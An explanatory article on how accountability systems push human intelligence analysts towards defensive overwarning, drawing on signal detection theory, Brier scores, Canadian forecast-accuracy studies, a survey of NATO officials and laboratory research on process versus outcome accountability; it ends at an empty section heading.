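# Accountability systems meant to stop intelligence analysts from overwarning

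## What is defensive overwarning, and what does accountability have to do with it?

Governments employ intelligence analysts partly to warn them of threats such as an invasion, a terrorist attack, a coup in an allied country or a rival's secret weapons programme. The evidence is usually thin and ambiguous, so analysts sometimes give false warnings or miss real threats. Defensive overwarning means warning more often, or stating higher probabilities, than the evidence supports, to avoid blame for a threat that nobody flagged. Analysts have a career incentive to overwarn if those who hold them to account, including superiors, legislators, commissions of inquiry and the press, punish missed attacks far more heavily than false alarms.

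### Four results, one of them invisible

An analyst may or may not warn of a possible threat, and the threat may or may not materialise. Signal detection theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar, has a name for each of these four combinations.

| | The threat materialises | The threat does not materialise |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst warns | Hit | False alarm |
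| The analyst does not warn | Miss | Correct all-clear |

A miss leads to casualties and an inquiry, and a false alarm leads to the cost of precautions and some irritated officials, but nothing happens after a correct all-clear, so nobody investigates it. The psychologist Gary McClelland makes this point in his chapter of Fischhoff and Chauvin's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a collection of papers from the US National Research Council. Without a running score, he argues, outsiders judge agencies by a few spectacular events, most of them failures. The public remembers the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction but gives no credit for all the countries without such weapons that the United States did not invade.

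Even successful warnings get little recognition. Jack Davis of the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, which studies and teaches analytic method, observed in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002) that neither the agency's analytic directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of them. Analysts therefore learned about warning mostly from the cases that went wrong. All-clears are even harder to recognize, because many consist of saying nothing and so leave no document that anyone could later mark as correct.

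It can also be hard to tell which of the four boxes a warning belongs in. If a government acts on a sound warning and the enemy calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers list such self-negating prophecies among the standard objections to grading analysts on accuracy in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011). Their example is the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. People still dispute whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

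### The warning threshold

How likely must a threat be before a warning makes sense? Let p be the probability that the threat materialises, given everything the analyst knows. Let B be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, each measured by how much worse it is than the right response would have been. An analyst who warns will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − p)A. Staying quiet has an expected cost of pB. Warning is the cheaper course when

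pB > (1 − p)A,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > A/(A + B).

The right-hand side is the warning threshold, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls towards zero as misses become relatively worse.

Suppose a missed attack does the country nine times as much damage as a false alarm. The country's threshold for a warning is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The analyst bears blame rather than the country's losses. If blame for a miss is 99 times as heavy as blame for a false alarm, the analyst's threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The analyst will therefore warn when the probability of an attack is between 1% and 10%, even though the country would not want those warnings if it knew the odds.

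In a hundred cases, each with a 5% chance that the threat is real, warning every time produces about 95 false alarms, for a loss to the country of one unit each, or 95 in total. Staying silent every time produces about five misses at nine units each, or 45, so silence is better for the country. But the analysts would receive 95 units of blame for warning and 495 for staying silent, so warning is better for them. Nobody in this example is careless or dishonest, and better evidence about the country's losses would not change what the analysts do.

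A low threshold for warning doesn't prove that an analyst is overwarning. Tetlock and Mellers mention the position that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, that even a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon was too much. If a country regards missing that threat as 99 times worse than a false alarm, an analyst who warns at 1% is serving it faithfully. The problem arises when analysts weigh misses against false alarms differently from the country they serve.

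An analyst can also overwarn by inflating a probability instead of sounding an alarm. Suppose an official takes precautions whenever an estimate exceeds 10%. An analyst who privately believes the probability is 5% can trigger those precautions by writing 12%. This does more harm than sounding an alarm, because the official cannot recover the analyst's true estimate. Tetlock and Mellers record the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence of this practice, which holds that underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one that an inflated probability is reasonable if nothing else will produce the right policy.

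### Why rare threats make false alarms plentiful

The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind occur, strongly affects what good warning looks like. McClelland, in Fischhoff and Chauvin, illustrates this with a drug test. A company tests 1,000 employees, of whom 2% use drugs. The test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so it flags 19 of the 20 users and 49 of the 980 non-users. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged use drugs, although the test is more accurate than physicians are at diagnosing appendicitis.

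Terrorist attacks are rarer than that, so even an excellent warning service will raise many more false alarms than hits. If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. Each of those 68 alarms would be justified, since the chance was 28%, well above that threshold. To tell prudent warning from the defensive kind, a critic needs to know how probable the threats were when the analysts warned, not just how many alarms were false.

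A frightened analyst may also need very little evidence to warn. If the base rate is 2%, meaning that 2% of suspicious cases are real threats, the odds of a real threat before any further evidence are 1 to 49. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the threat is real divided by its probability if the threat is not real. The evidence must be about 5.4 times as probable under a real threat to reach the country's threshold (odds of 1 to 9), but a ratio of about one half is enough to reach the analyst's threshold (odds of 1 to 99). The analyst will therefore warn with no evidence beyond the base rate, and will still warn when new evidence is mildly reassuring.

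### Moving the threshold and improving discrimination

Signal detection theory distinguishes two ways analysts can reduce misses, and people who demand fewer misses may want either one. Analysts can lower their threshold for warning, which adds false alarms. Or they can improve their discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, which allows them to reduce both misses and false alarms.

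It treats evidence as a matter of degree. Real threats tend to produce stronger signs than harmless situations do, but the two ranges overlap. In the overlap, an analyst under any amount of pressure will make some mistakes, and can choose only whether to miss more threats or raise more false alarms. The standard measure of discrimination, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations. Estimating it means converting the hit rate (the share of real threats that draw a warning) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless situations that draw one) into standard deviations on a bell curve, then subtracting the second from the first. The figures below assume two bell curves of equal width.

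| Analyst | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Middling threshold | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Lenient threshold | 98% | 50% | 2 |
| Middling threshold, sharper analyst | 93% | 7% | 3 |

The first three analysts are equally skilled, but the lenient one will look brilliant and the strict one negligent after a disaster, and their reputations will reverse after an embarrassing false alarm. Only the analyst in the last row knows more than the others, because that analyst has better information or uses it better.

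Tetlock and Mellers conclude from this model that unless a system of accountability changes how well analysts process information, or what information they process, it can only alter the mix of their errors. They see value in bringing analysts' thresholds into line with what the organisation wants, but regard this as a separate task from making forecasts more accurate. Aligning thresholds is the central task in correcting defensive overwarning. The complaint against the analyst in the earlier example was not about lack of skill, and a reform that moved the threshold from 1% back to 10% would cure the fault even if discrimination stayed the same.

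### Accountability ping-pong

Analysts who hold back are accused of failing to warn, as Davis noted, and those who press their warnings are accused of crying wolf. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a second 2011 work by Tetlock and Mellers, describes how an agency responds to these opposing complaints. After a miss, critics attack the agency for failing to connect the dots, so it lowers its threshold for alerts and becomes more prone to false alarms. When these earn it a reputation for alarmism, it raises the threshold again and accepts a greater risk of another miss. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong", with the agency as the ball. The agency may go through these changes without getting any better at telling real threats from harmless situations.

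Tetlock and Mellers also expect the game to do lasting damage. They think an agency criticised from both sides learns to think in the short term, builds offices that mainly serve to make it look rigorous, and obscures its own record to give critics less to attack. If accuracy were measured openly instead, they think, analysts who fear misses and analysts who fear false alarms could both achieve more hits with fewer false alarms. They acknowledge that the size of this gain is speculation, since no one knows how accurate the agencies are or how predictable the world is.

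The historical evidence for the cycle is suggestive at best. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a miss, and the false alarm over Iraqi weapons followed soon after. McClelland, in Fischhoff and Chauvin, adds two cases from the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors; the Americans had tracked the aircraft but had not judged it hostile. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks it likely that the first disaster changed commanders' thresholds in the Gulf, and he cites laboratory work in which people shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. But two pairs of events cannot establish that one error caused the next, and the analysts who assessed Iraq's arsenal faced a different question from those who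 had tracked al-Qaeda. Separate evidence is needed to show whether analysts overwarn and whether blame is the reason.

### What analysts answer for

Tetlock and Mellers define accountability as who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. What analysts must answer for matters most in removing the incentive to overwarn.

Under process accountability, analysts answer only for how they reached a judgment. A reviewer might ask whether they described the reliability of their sources, considered other explanations and separated evidence from assumption. Under outcome accountability, analysts answer only for whether the judgment proved accurate. Hybrid accountability combines the two. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of some banking firms, which let traders profit from good results only within set risk limits and may dismiss a trader who makes "too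 much money" by breaking those limits.

Blaming analysts for a missed attack is a crude form of outcome accountability. It focuses on one outcome, chosen because it was terrible, and ignores the hundreds of other judgments the same analysts made. Two biases make the blame harsher. People who know what happened exaggerate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias), and they tend to judge a decision more by its result than by the care that went into it (outcome bias). Few people investigating an attack will accept that an analyst who gave it a 3% chance may have been exactly right, even though events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen.

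### Calibration and the Brier score

Fairer outcome accountability has to look at many forecasts together. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 20% of the events that an analyst gives a 20% chance should happen, and if only 5% do, the analyst is overstating the danger. But if coups occur in 2% of countries each year, a forecaster who answers 2% for every country is well calibrated and still doesn't help anyone decide which country to watch. That decision requires discrimination, the ability to rank likelier threats above less likely ones. Overstating every probability in the same proportion hurts calibration but not discrimination, because the ranking of the threats stays the same.

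The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each forecast, take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of these over all of a person's forecasts, and lower is better. An analyst who gives a coup a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on that forecast if there is no coup and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if there is one.

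Brier scores in the form used here run from 0 to 1. Some studies add up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no coup" as well as "coup", giving a scale from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so the 0.04 above becomes 0.08. Both forms are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

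## Do analysts overwarn, and is blame the cause?

Analysts who are blamed more for missed threats than for false alarms have a reason to overwarn, but that does not prove that they do. They might also overstate threats sincerely, because people find a danger easier to believe in once someone has described it, and a fairer system of blame would not change that. If fear of blame is the cause, analysts should report a higher probability than they believe, especially where a miss would be disastrous. If mistaken intuition is the cause, they should report what they believe and make the same mistake in a quiz with nothing at stake.

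Two large studies seem to contradict each other on whether analysts overwarn. Canadian intelligence analysts writing real reports for their government were slightly too cautious, while officials surveyed at military colleges were far too certain and leaned towards false positives.

### Six years of Canadian forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes directed the analysts' division, which covered the Middle East and Africa, and Mandel is a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency. The analysts chose from a fixed list of phrases with assigned probabilities, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive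 war within six months. The numbers stayed in internal drafts, so government readers saw only the phrases.

The two researchers started with 3,881 judgments. They excluded explanations of past events, conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), forecasts too vague to be assigned a number, and forecasts whose outcome remained ambiguous. Two experts from outside the division then established what had happened in each remaining case. As a test, both checked the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them.

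The forecasts were very accurate. About 94% fell on the right side of 50%, and the mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. The analysts' average probability differed from the base rate of the events by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. If analysts had been inflating every probability, the average would have been well above the base rate.

Most of the remaining error was underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%, so events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

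### Why underconfidence can hide overwarning

Underconfidence moves probabilities towards 50%, while overwarning raises the probability of a threat however likely it is. The figures below illustrate how analysts with different biases would rate three threats of varying likelihood. The underconfident analyst reports the square root of the true odds, the overconfident analyst reports their square, and the overwarning analyst triples them.

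| True chance of the threat | Underconfident analyst says | Overconfident analyst says | Overwarning analyst says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 96% |

Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of the Canadian error by stretching the probabilities away from 50% in both directions. Their formula turns a stated probability f into

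t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

which amounts to raising the odds to the power a. The best value for a was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. To correct analysts who inflated everything, the formula would have had to lower high and low probabilities alike.

But the top row of the table shows that underconfident analysts can still overwarn. When a threat has a 10% chance of occurring, the underconfident analyst and the overwarning analyst both say 25%, and an official will take the same needless precautions in response to either estimate. This row matters most because most threats that call for a warning are improbable. On the questions that the experts rated harder, the Canadian analysts were more underconfident below 50% than above it.

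Canadian analysts who consistently exaggerated dangers could also have produced much the same results as analysts who were merely cautious, because the forecasts mixed predictions that something would happen with predictions that it would not. One gave a 90% chance that distrust would prevent a country and an armed group from forming a closer alliance. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of war is 10% but writes 25% to be safe. Expressed as a chance of continued peace, the same forecast becomes 75% instead of 90%. Both versions look underconfident, and if analysts write about equally many of each kind, the inflation cancels out in the average.

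For the same reason, a false positive in this study (an event rated above 50% that did not occur) could be either an attack that never came or a peace agreement that collapsed. The data set that the Canadian government made public, also called *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020), lists each forecast's probability, outcome, difficulty, importance and time frame, and the analyst's experience, but not whether the event would have been a threat. To count false alarms, researchers would have to return to the original reports and identify which forecasts were about threats.

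Analysts could also warn defensively by using vague language. A nervous analyst can write that an attack "could" occur and claim afterwards to have warned of it. About 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these forecasts out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they treated each one as a 50% forecast, the mean Brier score rose only to 0.097. That settles the doubt about accuracy, but it doesn't show why the analysts chose those words.

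### Was it accountability that made the Canadians cautious?

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability makes analysts cautious. Analysts must defend their assessments to managers and sceptical readers, and they know how serious an error on an important question would be, whereas experts who take part in academic research usually answer anonymously. Earlier laboratory work had found that people become less overconfident when they must justify their judgments, and Mandel and Barnes think that years of the same pressure could make caution a professional norm.

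Their best evidence is that underconfidence was greatest on harder and more important forecasts. On their index, median underconfidence was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones, and 7.1 points for forecasts of greater importance to policy and 4.4 for the rest. The effect of difficulty was the reverse of that in most research, where people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Writing in the magazine Policy Options in 2014, Mandel attributed the pattern to the pressure on analysts to get the harder and more important calls right.

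This explanation is plausible but untested. The study did not measure how accountable the analysts felt, and it had no comparison group under less pressure. Difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. Managers and colleagues also reviewed the forecasts before publication, and compromise among several people could pull a probability towards the middle even if none of them feared blame.

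Fear of blame gives analysts reason to exaggerate a threat if they expect trouble only for missing one, but reason to hedge if they expect it for any error. The Canadians' errors look more like those of people who feared being wrong in either direction, although they did not hedge by staying near 50%, since they gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that agencies encourage this hedging. Training for analysts focuses on overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. If analysts hear only that they should be less sure of themselves, they will probably hedge every estimate, including the sound ones.

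### Were the Canadian questions easy?

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a reply to the Canadian study, argues that the analysts worked under favourable conditions. About 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and 96% less than a year. More than half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which is perfect or nearly perfect and suggests that many of the answers were fairly obvious. Experts rated the difficulty of the questions afterwards, when hindsight could have affected their ratings. That objection weakens the finding about harder questions as well as the finding about accuracy.

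In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) used a larger set of Canadian forecasts to test whether easy questions explained the analysts' accuracy. Across 2,013 forecasts, the analysts were again accurate and underconfident, and they were as skilful in reports' opening key judgments as in the rest of the text. If easy questions explained the results, near-certain forecasts should have separated events from non-events best, but they did so less well than the others. Another 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the collection, were worded too imprecisely to score.

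Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and added new analyses of the same data. They found high accuracy and significant underconfidence whether or not the analysts gave numbers with their forecasts. But accuracy fell substantially when they allowed for readers interpreting words such as "likely" in their own way. Some apparent overwarning may therefore arise when an official reads more danger into a phrase than the analyst intended.

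The repeated findings make it unlikely that the Canadian results were a fluke. However, they all come from one country's strategic assessments, and routine forecasts may reveal little about the rare cases in which analysts most fear missing a threat. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the most accurate analyst in a forecasting contest could have made only one error, and that error could be missing the Third World War. Similarly, an analyst could be well calibrated on a thousand ordinary questions and still exaggerate the threat on the three or four where a miss might end a career.

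Evidence from the United States is thinner and less consistent. For *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), Lehner, Michelson and Adelman asked readers to infer probabilities from the wording of ten published documents, then asked experts who had not seen the forecasts whether the events had occurred. At six of the seven levels of certainty with enough cases to judge, events happened less often than the wording implied. Only 7 of the 15 events that readers put at about 60% came true. Two of the documents were National Intelligence Estimates, the American agencies' joint assessments, and eight came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor. Both groups overstated probabilities slightly, by similar amounts. If fear of official inquiries were the main cause, the government's estimates should have overstated them more, although Lehner and his colleagues warn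 against drawing strong conclusions from so few documents.

### Officials with no attack to miss

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied a much larger group of people who had no reason to fear blame. He analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four military colleges, run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO, between 2015 and 2023. Nearly three-quarters were serving military personnel and the rest were civilians.

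Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. A typical statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials received feedback on their biases, but a wrong answer could not lead to an attack or an inquiry.

Their answers were overconfident. Statements that they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements that they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. A group of 775 online volunteers who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident, so the problem does not seem unique to the profession.

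The officials were 33 points too high when they said 90% and 22 points too low when they said 10%. Overconfidence alone would have made these errors equal. Half the difference between them, 5.5 points, is a rough measure of how far the officials leaned towards believing that statements were true.

That lean could have come from the way Friedman had worded the statements, so he ran an experiment. He wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and showed each official one version at random. For example, some officials estimated the chances that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 110% across all the questions and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280. The extra ten points amount to five per answer,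 very close to the figure from the first calculation.

This is good evidence that an upward bias exists without blame. Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they may tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them.

Either way, the bias favours the outcome named in the question. An official who considers whether a neighbour will attack leans towards predicting an attack. By the same logic, an official who considers whether a ceasefire will hold should lean towards predicting peace. The bias produces overwarning only because people who commission intelligence usually ask about the threat. Friedman's example is the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that organising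 the work around nuclear weapons may have made the error worse, and he recommends that analysts compare several explanations.

The officials did not overstate every danger. When they thought something was improbable, it was true about three times as often as they expected. An official who underestimates the chance of an attack in this way may fail to warn of it, so overconfidence can cause misses as well as false alarms.

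### What two minutes of training changed

Before they began, Friedman also had 689 of the officials, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading a briefing on earlier participants' overconfidence. It included a graph of the results and a note that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not, and 91% of the improvement came from stating less extreme probabilities.

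The gain was modest, and 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time. Everyone took the survey only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The briefing addressed excessive certainty and might not reduce the lean towards false positives. The result does show that information can reduce a bias of intuition without changing the officials' incentives. The same advice could make the Canadian analysts' judgements worse, because they were already less certain than they should have been.

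### Can both studies be right?

The studies differ in so many ways that their results need not conflict. The Canadian analysts were specialists who wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and submitted drafts to managers, whereas Friedman's officials gave quick answers on subjects many had never studied. All the Canadian judgments were forecasts, but only about 4% of those in the survey were. The survey's focus on current facts does not explain the contrast, because the officials' biases were even stronger on its forecasting questions, although Friedman notes that these may have been harder.

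Knowledge probably explains part of the difference, because someone who is right 94% of the time has much less room to be overconfident than someone who is guessing. Review by colleagues may explain some of the rest, though Friedman notes that groups sometimes amplify their members' biases instead of correcting them. The Canadian study is therefore the better guide to what careful strategic assessments contain, while the survey is the better guide to an officer's first reaction to an alarming report and to decisions that allow no time for review.

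The survey has the stronger design for identifying the cause of overwarning, because Friedman varied the wording at random and could measure its effect. The evidence on blame is a correlation between importance and caution, from a study that could not separate threats from other events. Blame may still have an effect, because neither study examined analysts who had just been through an inquiry into a missed attack. But officials with nothing to fear make a similar error, so an agency cannot assume that all its false alarms are attempts to avoid blame.

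None of these studies varied the penalty for missing an attack and then counted analysts' warnings. A direct test would give all analysts the same cases and tell a randomly chosen half that reviewers would examine only the attacks they missed. It would tell the rest that reviewers would examine misses and false alarms equally. Before writing an official estimate, each analyst would record a private one, with a reward for accuracy and a guarantee that no reviewer would see it. Half the questions would ask for the chance of an attack and half for the chance of no attack.

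If blame causes overwarning, analysts who expect to be scrutinized only for the threats they miss should report more danger officially than in private, however the question is worded. If intuition causes it, their private and official estimates should match, and both should shift with the wording. Both effects could well appear together, and the experiment would then also measure how much of the overwarning could be removed by changing incentives.

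## What did laboratory experiments find about accountability for process and for outcomes?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that vary what people are held accountable for, usually with students as participants and problems much simpler than an analyst's. They tell some participants that they will have to explain how they reached their judgments (process accountability) and others that only accuracy will count (outcome accountability), then compare how well the two groups do. The results mostly favour process accountability, but the advantage looks smaller in recent work than in the early studies. In most of the experiments, an overestimate counted against participants as much as an underestimate, so they had no reason to overwarn.

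### When does having to explain oneself help?

In their 1999 review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. They conclude that accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. This holds when the audience is also reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgments rather than about getting a particular answer.

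Tetlock's explanation is that people want approval but would rather not work hard for it. If they know what the audience thinks, they can simply agree. Otherwise, they have to think through objections from several directions. In a later review, *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) note that people who hear about the audience only after committing themselves tend to look for justifications and excuses, which is known as defensive bolstering.

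*Hour of Judgment*, Aljaž Sluga's doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes two of Tetlock's early experiments. In one, participants took positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew their audience's views leaned towards those views, while those who did not know them wrote private notes that showed more complex reasoning. The other experiment examined people's tendency to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Telling participants that they would have to justify their judgments weakened this tendency, but only if they were told before they began reading the evidence.

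### An inquiry as an audience

An analyst who expects an inquiry after any attack knows this before making a judgment, so the condition on timing seems to hold. But analysts usually judge a threat more than once. An analyst who told ministers in March that an attack was likely already has an opinion to defend in April, and expecting an inquiry may encourage the analyst to defend it. One who gave an all-clear in March has the same reason to discount new signs of danger.

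The condition that analysts not know their audience's views is even further from being met. An inquiry into an attack meets only because the attack happened, so analysts can predict years ahead that its members will think somebody should have given a warning. The easiest way to satisfy them is to warn. Analysts could therefore drift towards warning without calculating their chances of being blamed. They would find it much harder to tailor their work to a reviewer who picked old files at random, including warnings that came to nothing.

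Professionals, like students, give in to this pressure. The experiment in *Do the Right Thing* put account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Inquiries can usually spend months reading secret files, so they are well informed about the attack. But they have little reason to study the many similar signals that led nowhere, so they know little about the base rate.

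Inquiries examine how analysts reasoned, but evaluators find it hard to judge reasoning apart from its result. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) studied evaluations of auditors who had all shown an appropriate level of suspicion about a company's accounts. Evaluators rewarded the auditors who found a misstatement and penalised those who found none. The study replicated an earlier result, and the researchers tried to reduce the effect but failed.

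An auditor who investigates properly and finds nothing is much like an analyst whose sound warning is followed by no attack. Outcome bias in auditing can therefore lead evaluators to penalize false alarms, which would discourage overwarning. The direction of the bias depends on which cases evaluators review. In inquiries held only after attacks, they review only the reasoning that preceded a miss.

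Analysts may regard a legislative hearing after an attack as a hunt for scapegoats, even though legislators have a right to ask questions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews research that found people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent. In experiments, close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy.

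### Sticking with a losing course

A standard test of judgment is whether people abandon a failing project or keep funding it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to get decision-makers to respond to evidence of failure. Three worked best: making a bad result less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and evaluating people on their decision process instead of the outcome. Participants evaluated on their process put less additional money into the failing project than those evaluated on its results.

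An agency that has warned of an invasion for months has staked its reputation on the forecast, and withdrawing the warning means admitting that the earlier reports may have been wrong. All three remedies could be adapted to this situation. Superiors could make it less damaging to withdraw a warning, analysts could write down beforehand what would lead them to withdraw it, and reviewers could ask whether the analysts had weighed the new evidence fairly. The same remedies would help analysts who had persisted in reporting that there was no threat.

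However, the finding on process accountability may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, from 2021, and records it as a failure. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then recruited more participants and strengthened the accountability instructions, but still found no effect.

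### Does process accountability improve probabilities?

Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates's 1996 experiments on the quality of people's judgments were closer to an analyst's work than studies of spending on failing projects. Participants under process accountability expected to be interviewed about how they had made their judgments. Those under outcome accountability learned that the experimenters would compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions.

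In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out that process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in another, but did not improve overall accuracy in either. This can happen with a measure such as the Brier score, because a gain in calibration or discrimination may be too small to show up in the total, or a loss in the other may cancel it.

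The gain in calibration is the more encouraging result for defensive overwarning, since overwarners state probabilities that are too high. But a forecaster can become better calibrated by being less extreme in both directions, which would do little for an analyst whose errors all overstate the danger. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that people who expected to explain their process used more irrelevant information. An analyst who had to account for every piece of reporting might do the same, and if most of the pieces sounded alarming, the estimate would rise.

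### Simple tasks and complex ones

How much process accountability helps may depend on how the pieces of evidence combine. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people learned to judge a quantity from several cues. They call a task elemental if each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer regardless of the other cues, and configural if the effect of one cue depends on the others.

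A task that Hoffmann and her colleagues used later shows what an elemental problem looks like. Participants estimated how poisonous an imaginary bug was from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The toxicity was

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄,

so a bug with values of 2, 1, 0 and 3 had a toxicity of 8 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14. Participants did not see the formula and had to work out the weights from feedback. For the configural version, the researchers added terms that multiplied cues together, so that a given wing length could mean very different things on different bugs.

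De Langhe and colleagues found that people who answered for their process did better on elemental tasks than people who answered for outcomes, but no better on configural tasks. They argued that people solve elemental problems by working out a rule and configural ones by remembering similar cases, and that having to explain their process encourages people to look for a rule but doesn't improve their memory. The size of the benefit also varied with people's analytical intelligence and how much they preferred to reason things out.

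Threat assessment probably has more in common with the configural task. A call-up of reservists or a convoy of fuel trucks near the border may just be part of an annual exercise. If both happen in a month with no scheduled exercise, they are a much stronger warning sign than the sum of the two taken separately. Experienced analysts often judge such situations by comparing them to earlier crises, and de Langhe's results give no reason to expect that making analysts explain the comparison would improve their judgments.

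Even the advantage in elemental tasks looks modest. Sluga repeated the main comparison and found effects in the same direction but about half the size, with much weaker statistical support. Process accountability may have helped participants state what they had learned about the task, but it did not make their confidence better calibrated than outcome accountability did.

### Is process accountability good, or is outcome accountability bad?

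When the process group outperforms the outcome group, explaining may have helped the first or pressure over results may have hurt the second. Comparing process accountability with no accountability can separate these two causes, and Hoffmann and her colleagues did this with the bugs. Participants judged 250 of them and got feedback after each one. At 20 randomly chosen points, those in the justification group had to explain a judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. The better the reproduction, the more likely the participant was to win a €50 voucher. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

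Justifying judgments made no difference to accuracy. In the elemental task, with 110 participants, the typical error on the new bugs was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale for those who had justified their judgments and 5.8 for those who had not. The researchers calculated that this result was about eleven times as likely if justification brought no benefit as if it brought one. In the configural task, with 144 participants, the typical error was 6.2 with justification, 5.5 without it, and 5.7 for a third group that had only broken its judgments into parts. The analysis again favoured no difference between the conditions.

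Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may make judgments worse, which would explain why process accountability looks good by comparison. If so, an agency that stopped blaming analysts for results could gain most of the benefit without adding reviews. Their evidence isn't decisive, because they paid every participant for accuracy and so gave the comparison group some outcome accountability. They also think that expecting an interview might have put more pressure on people than a written explanation did.

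The researchers also rated how much information each explanation contained. These ratings were almost unrelated to how well people judged the bugs, with correlations of −0.03 in one experiment and 0.16 in the other. Many participants mentioned only superficial features. People often cannot say how they reach a judgment, so a reviewer who grades analysts on their reasoning may end up rewarding fluent explanations.

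### Stress, guidance and cover

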